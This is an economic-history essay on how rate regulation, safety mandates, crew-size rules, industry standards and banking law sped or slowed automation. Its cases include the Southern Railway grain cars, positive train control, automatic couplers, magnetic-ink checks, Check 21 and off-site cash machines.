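Federal regulators did both, depending largely on what they were regulating. Economic regulation controlled what railroads could charge, which lines they could close and whether they could merge. The Interstate Commerce Commission ran this regulation for most of the twentieth century, and mostly slowed the use of better equipment. The Commission also regulated safety, which covers how railroads run their trains, until the new Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) took over in 1967. Safety regulators have made railroads install machines they would not have bought, but have also limited how far those machines could replace workers.

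### Southern Railway's big grain cars

In 1960 the Southern Railway received its first "Big John" grain cars, aluminum hoppers that carried 97 tons each, according to *Southern Big John Confusion*, a discussion on a railroad hobbyists' forum. Cars in a later order carried 100 tons. Much of the country's grain still traveled in boxcars, which took a lot of manual work to unload, while a hopper car empties through the bottom. One contributor says the new cars carried about a third more than older ones, which means 10,000 tons of grain would need 100 of the 100-ton cars instead of 133 older ones.

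The cars would be profitable only if Southern could fill them, and barges on the Tennessee and Cumberland rivers were carrying much of the grain it wanted. In August 1961 Southern proposed cutting its rates by roughly 60 percent for customers who shipped several carloads at once. Railroads had to file new rates with the Commission, and competitors could object. Barge and trucking companies objected, and the Commission suspended the rates for seven months, the longest the law allowed.

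The barge companies reasonably argued that a railroad could price below cost until its rivals left the river, then raise its rates again. But Congress had told the Commission in 1958 not to keep one carrier's rates high just to protect another's traffic, and Southern argued that its cars really were cheaper to run.

When the suspension ran out, a barge company, Arrow Transportation, asked the courts to keep the old rates in place. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in October 1962 (*Arrow Transportation Co. v. Southern Railway Co*, 1962) and ruled the next April that courts could not prolong a suspension. Southern then began charging its new rates. That summer the Commission ordered it to raise them, but a lower court set the order aside. The appeal reached the Supreme Court in January 1965 (*Arrow Transportation Co. v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway Co*, 1965), and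 the Commission approved Southern's rates later that year. The forum's contributors disagree over whether the Court or the Commission ruled for Southern, probably because both played a part.

Southern waited a little under two years to charge its rates and about four years for the last ruling. Nobody had banned the car, but the adoption test depends on the saving per ton times the number of tons, and the Commission controlled the price that would attract those tons. Southern's delay was short compared with the decades Bell took to adopt dial. The Commission probably did more harm by discouraging other railroads from trying something similar, though court records can't show how many it discouraged.

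### Were Canadian railways more productive?

Economists first estimated the cost of rate regulation by looking at freight that went by the wrong kind of transport, such as by truck when rail was cheaper. They generally found small losses. Caves, Christensen and Swanson explain in *The High Cost of Regulating U.S. Railroads* that many suspected slow productivity growth had cost far more, but to measure that they needed to know how productive the railroads would have been with less regulation.

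*Productivity in U.S. Railroads, 1951-1974* (1980) found that railroad productivity, meaning output relative to all inputs combined, grew by 1.5 percent a year. The conventional method had overstated this growth at 3.6 percent. Over 23 years, the lower rate produces a total gain of about 41 percent, compared with about 126 percent at the higher rate.

Part of the difference comes from how the two methods combine different kinds of traffic. The conventional method weights each kind by its share of revenue, while Caves and colleagues weighted it by its effect on cost. Suppose freight grows by 20 percent while passenger traffic halves. If freight brings in 90 percent of revenue, the conventional method shows output rising by 13 percent. If passenger traffic accounts for a quarter of costs, the cost-based method shows a rise of only 2.5 percent. Regulation made this problem worse, since regulated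 prices can stay far from costs for a long time.

Canadian railways were then less regulated than American ones, with wide freedom over their rates, especially after a 1967 law. Caves, Christensen and Swanson (1981), in *Economic Performance in Regulated and Unregulated Environments*, found that the productivity of Canadian railways had grown far faster than that of American railroads and had reached a higher level, although natural conditions favored the American railroads.

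This is good evidence that American railroads were falling short of their potential, but weaker evidence that rate regulation was the reason. American railroads took much longer than the Canadian Pacific to settle the dispute over diesel firemen, so labor rules probably explain some of the gap. Caves and colleagues also weighted Canadian traffic with cost estimates from American railroads, which may not have fitted Canadian conditions.

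### What happened when Congress loosened the rules

The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let American railroads set most of their own rates, sign private contracts with customers and close lines more easily. The Commission could still limit rates where a customer had no real alternative to one railroad. A railroad could now offer by contract the kind of volume discount that Southern had fought over for four years.

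The table shows the change at the largest railroads, known as Class I. A ton-mile is one ton of freight carried for one mile.

| | Employees | Ton-miles (billions) | Ton-miles per employee (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 458,000 | 919 | 2.0 |
| 1990 | 216,000 | 1,034 | 4.8 |
| 2000 | 168,000 | 1,466 | 8.7 |

Railway employment had been shrinking long before the Staggers Act, by roughly 2 percent a year from about 566,000 in 1970. In the 1980s it fell by about 7 percent a year while traffic grew. In 1981 Caves and colleagues expected the Act to bring only modest benefits at first. They later conceded, in the Cato Institute's *Staggers Act 30 Years Later*, that some of their forecasts had been "overly cautious and pessimistic."

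The Act was not the only cause of the change. Large railroads sold many minor lines to small companies, so some workers left the Class I figures without leaving the industry. Local agreements also removed a brakeman from many trains in these years. Still, railroads had much more reason to press for such agreements once they could turn lower costs into lower rates to win traffic.

So economic deregulation probably sped up the loss of railroad jobs, although the Act did not require anyone to buy a machine.

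### Ordering a machine by a date

Safety regulators could require railroads to automate. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train control on one passenger division each by 1925. The system applies the brakes if the engineer passes a stop signal. A second order in 1924 covered another division on most of the same railroads.

The equipment was expensive to install and maintain, and the railroads argued that ordinary signals and safer road crossings would save more lives for the same money. The argument was strong because many divisions did not yet have automatic signals of any kind. In 1928 the Commission largely accepted it and decided not to order any more of the equipment.

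After a collision at Naperville, Illinois, killed 45 people in 1946, the Commission tried a different rule. Any railroad that wanted to run trains at 80 miles an hour or more had to install train control or signals inside the cab. Most railroads held their trains to 79 because that was cheaper than buying the equipment. The rule slowed trains, and probably made them safer, but it did little to spread the technology.

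Congress gave railroads no such way out in 2008. That September a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress ordered railroads to install Positive Train Control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain dangerous chemicals. PTC uses satellite positioning, radio and onboard computers to stop a train before it hits another, takes a curve too fast, enters a work zone or runs through a switch in the wrong position.

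The railroads would not have bought positive train control for its safety benefits alone, since the FRA estimated that the costs were around twenty times as large as those benefits. As the original deadline at the end of 2015 approached, the railroads warned that they would have to stop carrying passengers and some chemicals on unfinished lines. That October, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. They finished in the last days of 2020, five years late, but they had equipped about 57,500 miles of route in twelve years with a system that barely existed when Congress passed the law. Congress had also postponed the deadline it set in 1893 for couplers and air brakes.

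### How a safety system became the case for smaller crews

Positive train control (PTC) cost the industry more than $15 billion, according to Wilner (2021) in *Rail Labor Ordered to Negotiate Crew Size*. He argues that it also makes a one-person crew possible, because it guards against the human errors that a second person is there to catch. He finds it ironic that SMART-TD, the union representing conductors, had been among PTC's most outspoken supporters. Wilner has been an official of both the railroads' trade association and the union that became SMART-TD.

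Congress's order to install positive train control (PTC) strengthened the financial case for removing the conductor. Without it, a railroad that wanted one-person trains would have had to weigh the cost of PTC against the wages it would save. Once PTC was mandatory, the railroad had to pay for it whether or not it kept the conductor, so any wages saved were a gain. A mandate to install one technology can therefore speed the replacement of workers it didn't address.

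The railroads could not simply act on this, because many of their crew agreements barred either side from reopening the subject. In July 2021 arbitrators decided that some of these bans did not cover minimum crew size. The union SMART-TD therefore had to bargain over it at BNSF and Norfolk Southern and on about half of Union Pacific, which together employed more than 60 percent of the conductors at the largest railroads. Some railroads had already offered displaced conductors full pay and benefits until retirement, without requiring them to report for work. The union's leaders urged members to reject any such deal.

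The engineers' union had less to lose from one-person crews. Its agreement with BNSF would raise engineers' pay if the railroad adopted them, and Wilner thought similar offers elsewhere could weaken the union's support for two-person crews. In 1964 its members had likewise won extra pay for working without a fireman.

### Does a train need two people?

The FRA has reached different conclusions on this question within a decade, based on much the same evidence. The Eleventh Circuit recounts this history in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), which upheld the current rule.

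In July 2013 a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions killed 47 people. The FRA asked an advisory committee to study crew size, but the committee's working group could not agree. In 2016 the agency proposed requiring at least two crew members on most trains. It admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were less safe. Canadian investigators had not been able to conclude that crew size contributed to the disaster.

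In 2019, under President Trump, the agency withdrew the proposal, citing the same lack of data, and declared that states could not set their own minimums. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size* reports that a federal appeals court in California threw this out in 2021. The court found that the agency had proposed a two-person minimum but in effect adopted a national one-person rule, without following its usual procedures. It also found that the missing data couldn't justify overriding the states.

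The FRA started again in 2022 and issued a final rule in April 2024. It pointed to freight trains that could be nearly three miles long and to the rate of accidents caused by human error, which rose more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. It also relied on about 13,500 public comments, more than 98 percent of which supported the rule. One former engineer described a conductor who ran out onto the front of the locomotive to warn a small child off the track after the horn and bell had failed.

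The rule does not ban one-person crews. A railroad's path to using them depends on its size and on what it carries:

| Type of operation | What the railroad must do |
|---|---|
| Small or mid-size railroad that had run one-person trains for at least two years before June 10, 2024 | Notify the FRA, adopt safety rules and fit an alerter, a device that stops the train if the engineer does not respond |
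| Small or mid-size railroad starting one-person trains without hazardous materials | The same |
| Largest railroads, and any railroad starting to carry hazardous materials with one person | Submit a detailed risk assessment, go through 60 days of public comment and wait for approval, normally within 120 days of applying, then report every year |

To win approval, a railroad must show that the smaller crew would be "as safe or safer" than two people. Under the 2022 draft, the smaller crew only had to be "consistent with railroad safety." The FRA found that conductors perform eight safety functions that PTC does not, so a railroad can't rely on the system alone. The railroads told the court that the test was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice." Luczak's *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions* quotes the editor of Railway Age, who had reached a similar view. The court called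 the railroads' complaint speculation.

Much of the case was about the rule's cost. The FRA estimated it at $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for applications and for keeping exemptions. It counted no extra wages, because all the largest railroads already ran their main-line trains with at least two people. The railroads argued that the biggest cost was the future wage savings they would lose. In dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch agreed that the agency should have counted those savings, as it had in 2016, and wrote that it had not properly explained why its position had changed since 2019.

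The dissent seems right on the economics here, whatever the law requires. If the rule never delays a one-person train on a large railroad, it costs almost nothing there but prevents no accidents. It can prevent accidents there only by keeping conductors in jobs that the railroads would have cut. The FRA claimed the safety benefit without counting the cost of those jobs.

The majority had a good reply to the demand for better data. Serious rail accidents are rare, so waiting for statistical proof would mean waiting for enough one-person trains to crash. The majority quoted an earlier opinion that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee." That reasoning supports caution but doesn't establish when caution should end. Only railroads that run one-person crews can produce the data to show whether such crews are safe, and the smaller companies' annual experience may be a poor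 guide to a three-mile train.

The court ruled two to one on August 11, 2026, leaving the two-person crew rule in force. The railroads were "considering their options," according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. The second Trump administration had defended the rule, which the Biden administration wrote, and BLET, the engineers' union, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for that defense.

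The unions also want Congress to put a two-person minimum into law, because a later administration could reverse a regulation, as SMART-TD's *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act Builds Momentum* argues. In May 2026, a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add a rail safety measure with that mandate to a large transportation bill. Trump had endorsed the measure while seeking union support for the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the Senate committees had not published their version of the bill by the end of that month.

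### Who inspects the track?

Federal rules require people to inspect busy main lines by eye, in most cases twice a week. Railroads also run vehicles, some of them ordinary freight cars, with lasers and cameras that measure the track. These systems are good at finding rails that have spread apart or sunk, which inspectors can easily miss. They are not designed to find some other defects, such as a blocked drain beside the line.

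A railroad can add these machines without approval, but it needs a waiver from the FRA to cut visual inspections. The agency granted BNSF a waiver for part of its network in 2021 but refused to extend it to more lines the next year. In March 2023 a federal appeals court in New Orleans set the refusal aside because the FRA had not adequately explained it. In December 2025 the agency granted an industry-wide waiver that let railroads cut visual inspections to one a week where they use the machines. The railroads had asked for two a month.

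The rule requires people to inspect the track rather than a particular result, such as how quickly a railroad finds and repairs a defect, so a better machine doesn't by itself satisfy it. A railroad that buys one has to pay for both the machine and the inspectors until the FRA agrees to a change.

### Brakes and accelerators

When a railroad needs permission to act, the old arrangement stays in place while the regulator decides. The regulator loses little by delaying, but anyone who profits from the old arrangement can gain a lot. The barge companies could keep their customers for another two years without winning their case against Southern's rates. Delay protects the old arrangement most when the law gives such rivals a formal right to object, and least when the regulator must decide by a fixed date or the change takes effect anyway. The seven-month limit on suspensions set such a deadline,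 and the barge companies went to court to get around it.

The crew-size rule handles permission differently, since small railroads can go ahead after giving notice and only riskier operations must wait for approval. It also sets a test for approval, whereas the Commission had no simple test when it reviewed grain rates. But the FRA's 120-day target for decisions is not binding, and if the agency refuses, the railroad must keep the conductor on the train.

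A mandate can push a technology into use even when the technology fails the adoption test, as PTC did. It works only if it sets a deadline, carries a penalty the government is willing to impose, and leaves no cheaper way to comply. The 2015 deadline lacked a believable penalty because the government could not let the railroads stop running, and the 79-mile-an-hour rule left railroads a cheaper way to comply.

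The measure that the House committee approved in 2026 would both fix the crew at two people and order railroads to install more equipment that detects faults in passing trains. Railroads say it would cost them billions, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. Its supporters point to the Norfolk Southern train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026) says that the train passed three trackside detectors, which recorded a wheel bearing getting hotter, but company policy did not require the crew to stop until it was too late. The bill would therefore also regulate when a railroad must stop a train after a warning.

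## What did common technical standards do to the pace?

Some machines are worth little to a company until other companies buy matching ones. The automatic coupler, which joins two freight cars without a worker stepping between them, is one example. Eli Janney patented a workable design in 1873. Fifteen years later, less than a tenth of American freight cars had safety couplers of any kind, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*. Railroads exchanged freight cars constantly, so a car with a new coupler spent most of its time next to cars with old ones.

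### Why agreement can matter more than the machine

Suppose an automatic coupler costs a railroad $2 a year per car. Crews couple each car 500 times a year, and the device saves one cent of labor each time the other car has one too. If every other car has one, it saves $5 a year, well above its cost. If only 10 percent do, it saves 50 cents, and the railroad loses money by installing it. The break-even point is 40 percent. Below that, each railroad does better to wait, although all of them would gain by switching together.

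Incompatible designs reduce the saving further. If every car has an automatic coupler but the cars are split equally among three designs that won't join one another, the saving is $1.67, which is less than the cost. Agreement on one design would triple the saving, while a slightly better coupler would change it little.

Another difficulty, which the example leaves out, is that the car's owner paid for the coupler, but whichever railroad was handling the car that day saved the labor.

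Railroads adopted new couplers and brakes much sooner on passenger cars, which rarely left their owners' lines, than on freight cars. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted Janney's coupler for its passenger cars in 1876 but kept the old kind on its 13,697 freight cars. In 1889, 92 percent of the country's passenger cars had automatic air brakes, which let the engineer stop the whole train from the locomotive, but less than 8 percent of its freight cars did. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, attributes much of this gap to the exchange of cars among companies, though the brake also had technical problems on long freight trains.

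### The car builders choose a shape

The old coupler was an iron loop called a link, held at each end by a pin. A brakeman stood between the cars as they came together, guided the link into its slot and dropped the pin. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* calls missing fingers the badge of an experienced worker.

The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired railroad cars, took up the question of a standard coupler in 1874 and then postponed a decision year after year. Inventors had taken out more than 900 coupler patents by 1875 and more than 4,000 by 1887. The association tested the better designs in the mid-1880s and recommended Janney's type in 1887.

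Hibberd (1903) explains in *Automatic Couplers* that the association standardized only the main dimensions and the outline of the part that grips the next car, and left the hinge and the lock to the manufacturers. By 1903 about eighty versions were in use, and all of them could connect to one another. The new coupler could also connect to the old link and pin, so a railroad could convert its cars gradually. In 1888 the owners of Janney's patent gave up part of their rights so that other firms could make matching couplers without paying them.

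This removed most of the obstacles a committee could remove, but the recommendation was not binding, and most railroads still waited. Several states passed their own laws. Massachusetts had its railroad commissioners approve particular couplers in 1884, three years before the car builders chose one. According to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), the state requirements conflicted and were hard for railroads to follow, which led some in the industry to ask for a federal law.

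### Congress sets a date

Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act, on March 2, 1893. From January 1, 1898, it required railroad cars used in interstate traffic to couple automatically on impact and to uncouple without crews having to go between them. It also required every train to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed.

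The Act gave the American Railway Association, the industry's own standards body, 90 days to choose a standard height for drawbars, the bars that hold the couplers. If the association failed to choose one, the Interstate Commerce Commission would.

Other clauses made it expensive to lag behind. A railroad with power brakes on enough of its own cars could refuse other companies' cars if their brakes wouldn't work with its own. A railroad with old equipment therefore risked losing through traffic, whereas before 1893 early adopters had been at a disadvantage. Each violation carried a $100 fine. Aldrich estimates in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 at the time, partly because courts usually ruled that workers had accepted the dangers of the job. The Act removed that defense when the equipment was illegal.

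Railroads asked for more time, and many blamed the depression of the mid-1890s. The Act allowed the Commission to extend the deadline, and it granted two more years in December 1897 and another seven months in December 1899. The law took full effect on August 1, 1900. The table's figures for 1897 and 1898 are from Hibberd, and those for 1889 and 1910 are from Webb's *The Economics of Railroad Construction*.

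| Date | Share with automatic couplers |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 8% |
| January 1897 | 49% |
| July 1897 | 54% |
| January 1898 | 61% |
| July 1898 | 70% |
| 1910 | 99% |

The share rose by between five and six percentage points a year until the start of 1897, then by about fourteen a year over the next eighteen months. The law was only part of the cause. Aldrich notes that railroads began installing the equipment after 1888 because it raised productivity as well as safety, and once about half the cars had matching couplers, buying one made sense even without a fine. The deadline probably mattered most for the railroads that were slowest to convert. Bell needed 28 years to convert its last quarter of telephones, while the railroads converted most of their last 30 percent of cars in about two years.

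The Act required a result but named no design, so automatic couplers of different types did not always work together. In August 1900 a brakeman named Johnson had to join a locomotive with a Janney coupler to a dining car with an older automatic type, the Miller hook, at Promontory, Utah. According to Past Paper Hero's *Johnson v. S. Pac. Co*, the two would not couple, so he went between them and lost his hand. A federal appeals court sided with the railroad, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in 1904.

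### Fewer injuries and more brakemen

McDonald gives yearly figures for trainmen, the group that included the brakemen. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed in coupling | Injured in coupling | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.9 | 29 |
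| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.7 | 11 |

The injury rate fell by more than three-quarters in nine years. Part of that drop came in 1894, too early for the law to explain much, and the depression probably reduced the amount of coupling. The couplers are a better explanation for the later decline. Both cars need them for a coupling to be automatic, so when half the cars have them and cars meet at random, only a quarter of couplings are automatic. Most of the benefit therefore comes late in adoption.

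The coupling death rate also fell among British trainmen, who mostly worked without automatic couplers. Aldrich gives their rate as 0.94 per thousand in 1889 and 0.74 in 1901, while the American rate fell from 1.73 to 0.78, roughly the British level.

The new equipment took over much of two of the brakeman's most dangerous tasks, coupling the cars and turning hand brakes from the tops of moving cars. The number of trainmen still rose by 57 percent between 1893 and 1908. The number of freight cars in the country roughly doubled between 1889 and 1910. In 1903, Hibberd knew of no coupler that could also join the brake pipes satisfactorily, so someone still had to connect them.

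Brakemen had less reason to oppose automatic couplers than firemen had to oppose diesel locomotives, because couplers protected brakemen's hands and traffic was growing. McDonald describes the rail unions as strong supporters of safety laws, and Invention & Technology calls them surprisingly passive about couplers, but neither describes them as opponents.

### A check that a machine could read

Banks had a similar problem with checks. People often deposit a check at a different bank from the one that must pay it, so at least two banks handle it. In the early 1950s clerks processed checks by hand, reading the name on each one to decide whose account to charge.

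Bank of America, then the largest bank in the world, asked the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) for a machine to do its bookkeeping. SRI developed ERMA, the Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting, which identified each check by reading numbers printed along the bottom in magnetic ink. SMECC's *SRI ERMA History* explains that the reader sensed only the magnetized ink, so a stamp or scribble over the numbers did not stop it from reading them. It could also detect a second check stapled behind the first.

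SRI demonstrated magnetic ink in July 1956 to a committee of the American Bankers Association, whose recommendation made it the industry standard. The association developed the code with check printers and equipment makers, according to BankersOnline. General Electric delivered 32 ERMA systems to Bank of America in 1959. The bank used them until 1970, according to History of Information's *Bank of America Implements ERMA and MICR*.

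The bankers chose a standard much faster than the car builders had, with fewer designs to choose from and a very large customer that had already paid for the development. Bank of America also needed less cooperation to begin, because much of its bookkeeping involved checks written by its own customers, who got their checkbooks from the bank. The machine could therefore pay off before other banks joined. Old checks were also easier to replace than old freight cars, since a checkbook runs out within months and a freight car lasts for decades. Clerks could still process checks that lacked the magnetic numbers.

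The Federal Reserve, which sorts and clears checks for other banks, helped spread the standard. In March 1962 its Chicago bank circulated the *Summary of Semiannual Survey of Commercial Bank Participation*, which covered participation in the association's program. A regular survey puts mild pressure on banks that lag behind. The Fed had more leverage than the association because banks that sent it checks that machines couldn't read relied on it to sort them by hand.

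ERMA could handle 33,000 accounts in the time a person took to handle 250, or 132 times as many, according to the Computer History Museum's *ERMA Can Do It*. The museum also says ERMA sped up check processing by 80 percent. That figure may be smaller because it covers the whole job, including steps that people still did.

Even so, the loss of bookkeeping work does not seem to have caused a crisis. *The development of the ERMA banking system* (Fisher and Mckenney, 1993) describes banks that could not keep up with the growing number of checks or retain their bookkeepers. When staff are leaving, a bank can cut posts through attrition, and the machine took over some work that banks could not find people to do.

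### Check 21 and the end of paper sorting

Magnetic ink automated the sorting of checks, but banks still had to transport the paper. The paying bank could insist on the original check, so a bank that wanted to send electronic images needed the agreement of every bank it dealt with.

Congress changed this with the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act (Check 21), which passed in 2003 and took effect in October 2004. It gave a printed copy of a check image the same legal force as the original. A bank could now send the image electronically and have a copy printed near any bank that still wanted paper, and no bank had to install anything. The equivalent in the coupler example would be a device that saves its full $5 a year whatever couplers the other cars have.

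When the law took effect, every check the Federal Reserve processed was on paper. By March 2010, almost 99 percent were images, according to the Federal Reserve (2010). By then the Fed had cut its paper-processing offices from 45 in 2003 to one, in Cleveland.

The Fed announced the first closures in February 2003, before Check 21 became law, because Americans were writing fewer checks. The number paid fell from about 50 billion in 1995 to 37 billion in 2003, according to Bank Systems & Technology. By law the Fed has to recover the costs of its payment services through fees over the long run, so it had good reason to close underused offices. It planned to be down to 32 sites by the end of 2004 and 23 by early 2006. The switch to images then sped up the closures. In 2007 the Fed expected to keep four full-service paper sites, but in November 2008 it decided that one would be enough.

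CU Times' *Fed's Plan to Close Nine Check Processing Centers Reflects Continuing Shift* (2004) reports that a net cut of 270 jobs was about 6 percent of the Fed's check-processing staff, which implies a total of roughly 4,500. About a year later the number was around 4,000. The 2007 plan removed another 1,740 jobs, according to Digital Transactions' *The Fed Says Just Four Check Sites Will Handle Paper by 2011*, and the move to a single site cut more. The Fed made some of the cuts through attrition and reassignment. In the 2004 round it also offered separation packages, extended medical coverage and help finding new work.

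### Did the committees hold automation back?

The car builders' committee took thirteen years to recommend a coupler, but a quick choice might have been worse. The Miller hook, a leading candidate in the mid-1870s, cost $100 a car in license fees, and Hibberd reports that it was always difficult to uncouple and could be impossible on a curve. The association's lack of power probably did more harm than its slowness, because so few railroads acted on the recommendation.

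The delay produced a better air brake. The association tested brakes on long freight trains at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887. The existing brake let air out at the front of the train, so the front cars slowed well before the rear ones, which then ran into them. By the end of 1887 George Westinghouse, the brake's inventor, had redesigned it so that the brakes came on at almost the same time along the whole train. The economic historian Albert Fishlow has suggested that railroads were right to wait, because air brakes raised productivity less than other improvements such as steel rails. Usselman replies that managers at the time did not know this.

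A stronger complaint is that a successful standard makes an old design hard to replace. American couplers still use an outline that dates from 1888, according to Railway Age's *Mechanical focus*. Westinghouse brought out a better freight brake in the 1930s, but railroads needed it on every car to get the full benefit. Three years later, about 30,000 cars had it, according to Time's *Air Brakes*. For comparison, the country had more than two million freight cars in 1910.

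British cars already had a different design, with buffers at the sides, and the American coupler didn't suit most of them. A government bill that could have forced railways to adopt an automatic coupler failed in 1899. Germany is still working on the change, and in September 2026 its government set aside almost 36 million euros for further trials of automatic couplers on freight trains, according to Bahnblogstelle's *Bund fördert Pionierzüge mit digitaler Kupplung im Güterverkehr* (2026).

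Magnetic ink may have had a similar effect, since it made paper checks cheap to process and so reduced the pressure to replace them.

### Who stands behind the standard

Voluntary standards worked well when a company could gain by adopting them before others did, and poorly otherwise. The car builders' outline made widespread adoption possible but gave no railroad a reason to go first. Most AI standards are also voluntary.

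A dominant buyer can solve that problem by setting the standard for its own network. Bell chose its dial lettering on its own, and the Indian government introduced an automatic coupler on its state railways in 1883, four years before the American recommendation. Some large western railroads, whose common ownership made it easier to act together, fitted air brakes to freight cars early. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had them on at least 75 percent of its freight cars, while most freight cars in the country still had none. This approach works only for the buyer's own equipment, and banks later ran into the same limit when they wanted their cards to work in one another's cash machines.

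A law can bind every company, but it works much better when a usable standard already exists. Congress required automatic couplers six years after the industry had chosen a standard design, and railroads converted about a million cars with an extension of two years and seven months. Congress required positive train control in 2008, before the system was ready, and the railroads finished five years late. Congress and regulators can also tighten a requirement in steps. A second act in 1903 required power brakes on half the cars in a train, and the Commission raised the share to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910.

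Check 21 shows that a legal change can speed automation without requiring anyone to buy a machine. The earlier law suggests that rules can also slow automation unintentionally. The right to demand an original check was not a rule about technology, but it kept trucks and planes carrying paper after banks had the equipment to send images.

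## How did banking law pace the cash machine?

Like the old law on checks, restrictions on where, or in how many places, a bank could do business slowed automation unintentionally. In 1975 and 1976 federal courts ruled that a bank's machine in a supermarket or shopping center was legally a branch, so in many places the bank couldn't install it. Banks had a way around these rulings within two years, and the rulings explain little of the time the machines took to spread. The older branching laws behind them probably caused more delay, because they kept American banks small, and small banks were slower to buy the machines.

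### Why American banks had so few offices

States began restricting branches in the nineteenth century. According to Jayaratne and Strahan (1999), in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, one aim was to stop bankers from choosing remote offices where customers would struggle to redeem their banknotes. Another was to keep financial power from concentrating in a few large banks. Inefficient banks probably liked the protection from competition too. In 1975 only 14 states let a bank open branches anywhere in the state. Twelve allowed no branches, a system called unit banking, and the rest allowed limited branching. A Pennsylvania bank, for example, could open branches only in its home county and neighboring counties.

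These were state laws, but many banks held federal charters. Before 1927, federal law gave these national banks little or no right to open branches. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's later account, 580 state banks and 91 national banks were running 2,054 branches between them by the end of 1923. The Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury official who supervises national banks, warned that unlimited branching by state banks would eventually destroy the national banking system.

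Congress responded with the McFadden Act of 1927. As amended in 1933, it let a national bank open a branch only where state law would let a state bank open one, and never outside its home state. The Act's definition of a branch covered any place of business where "deposits are received, or checks paid, or money lent" (quoted in *Independent Bankers Ass'n of America v. Smith*, D.C. Cir. 1976).

Branching limits inconvenienced commuters. Smith (1975), then Comptroller, estimated in the speech *Same Time, Next Year* that about three in ten workers in the fifty largest metropolitan areas crossed a city, county or state line on the way to work. Almost half of them lived under restrictive branching laws, and many couldn't use the same bank near home and near work. A cash machine in a factory or shopping center would have solved much of this problem without the bank opening a new office.

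### When is a machine a branch?

On December 11, 1974, Comptroller of the Currency James Smith ruled that off-site terminals were not branches. He saw them as a way to communicate with the bank, which did its business elsewhere. A national bank only had to give him 30 days' notice before installing one. It could put a machine across a state line, but machines it didn't share with other banks had to be within 50 miles. By July 9, 1975, 28 national banks in 17 states had given notice of 155 terminals.

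The Independent Bankers Association of America, which represented more than 7,300 banks, sued. The federal trial court in Washington struck down the ruling on July 31, 1975, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision the next year. The appeals judges reasoned that every terminal did at least one of the three things in the Act's definition. The Supreme Court had already held in 1969 that an armored car and a deposit box away from the bank were branches. The ruling would also have let national banks put machines where state banks could not, even though Congress had passed the Act to make the two kinds of bank equal.

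The judges saw an advantage in deciding early. They noted that without the trial court's order, national banks would already have had hundreds of off-site terminals and might have had to dismantle them if they later lost the case.

In Colorado, a unit-banking state, courts disagreed over whether an off-site cash machine was a branch. First National Bank of Fort Collins had installed one about three miles from its main office. The trial judge, Richard Matsch, considered each of the machine's functions separately (McMahon and Peck, 1977, *Off-Premises Customer-Bank Communication Terminals*). He ruled that taking deposits made it a branch but paying out cash from a checking account did not, because a customer pressing keys had not written a check. On that reading, banks could have put simple cash dispensers almost anywhere. But in August 1976 the appeals court held that setting up the machine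 was branch banking. By the end of that year, five federal appeals courts, including the First Circuit (1976), had treated off-site terminals as branches.

A national bank with enough capital and the Comptroller's approval could still put a machine in the wall of its own office, or anywhere state law would allow it a branch. Most early adopters seem to have needed no more than this. Smith reported a survey of 4,700 national banks, 97 percent of which replied. One in ten, or roughly 450 banks, had at least one cash machine. That was about sixteen times the number that had given notice of off-site terminals, though some banks may have held back from installing those because they expected the lawsuit to succeed.

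### A machine the bank did not own

The D.C. Circuit had said that a terminal was a branch if the national bank "established" it, and had defined this in parentheses as "owned or rented." The definition left a way around the courts. In November 1976 the Comptroller's office read it literally and concluded that a bank's customers could use a machine the bank neither owned nor rented without the machine counting as a branch. The office put this into a formal regulation in July 1982.

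New York law barred a bank from opening a branch in a town of 50,000 or fewer people if another bank had its main office there. Marine Midland Bank therefore could not open a branch in Canandaigua, a town of about 11,000 where Canandaigua National Bank had its main office. In January 1983 Marine agreed with Wegmans, a New York grocery chain with cash machines in 31 of its stores, that Marine's customers could use the machine in the Canandaigua store. Wegmans loaded the cash and maintained the machine, and Marine paid a fee for each transaction.

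Canandaigua National Bank and an association of New York's independent banks sued, and in April 1984 a trial court stopped Marine Midland from using the machine. The Second Circuit appeals court reversed that decision on February 27, 1985, in *Independent Bankers Association of New York State, Inc. v. Marine Midland Bank*. Some later accounts date the reversal to 1984, the year of the trial court's ruling.

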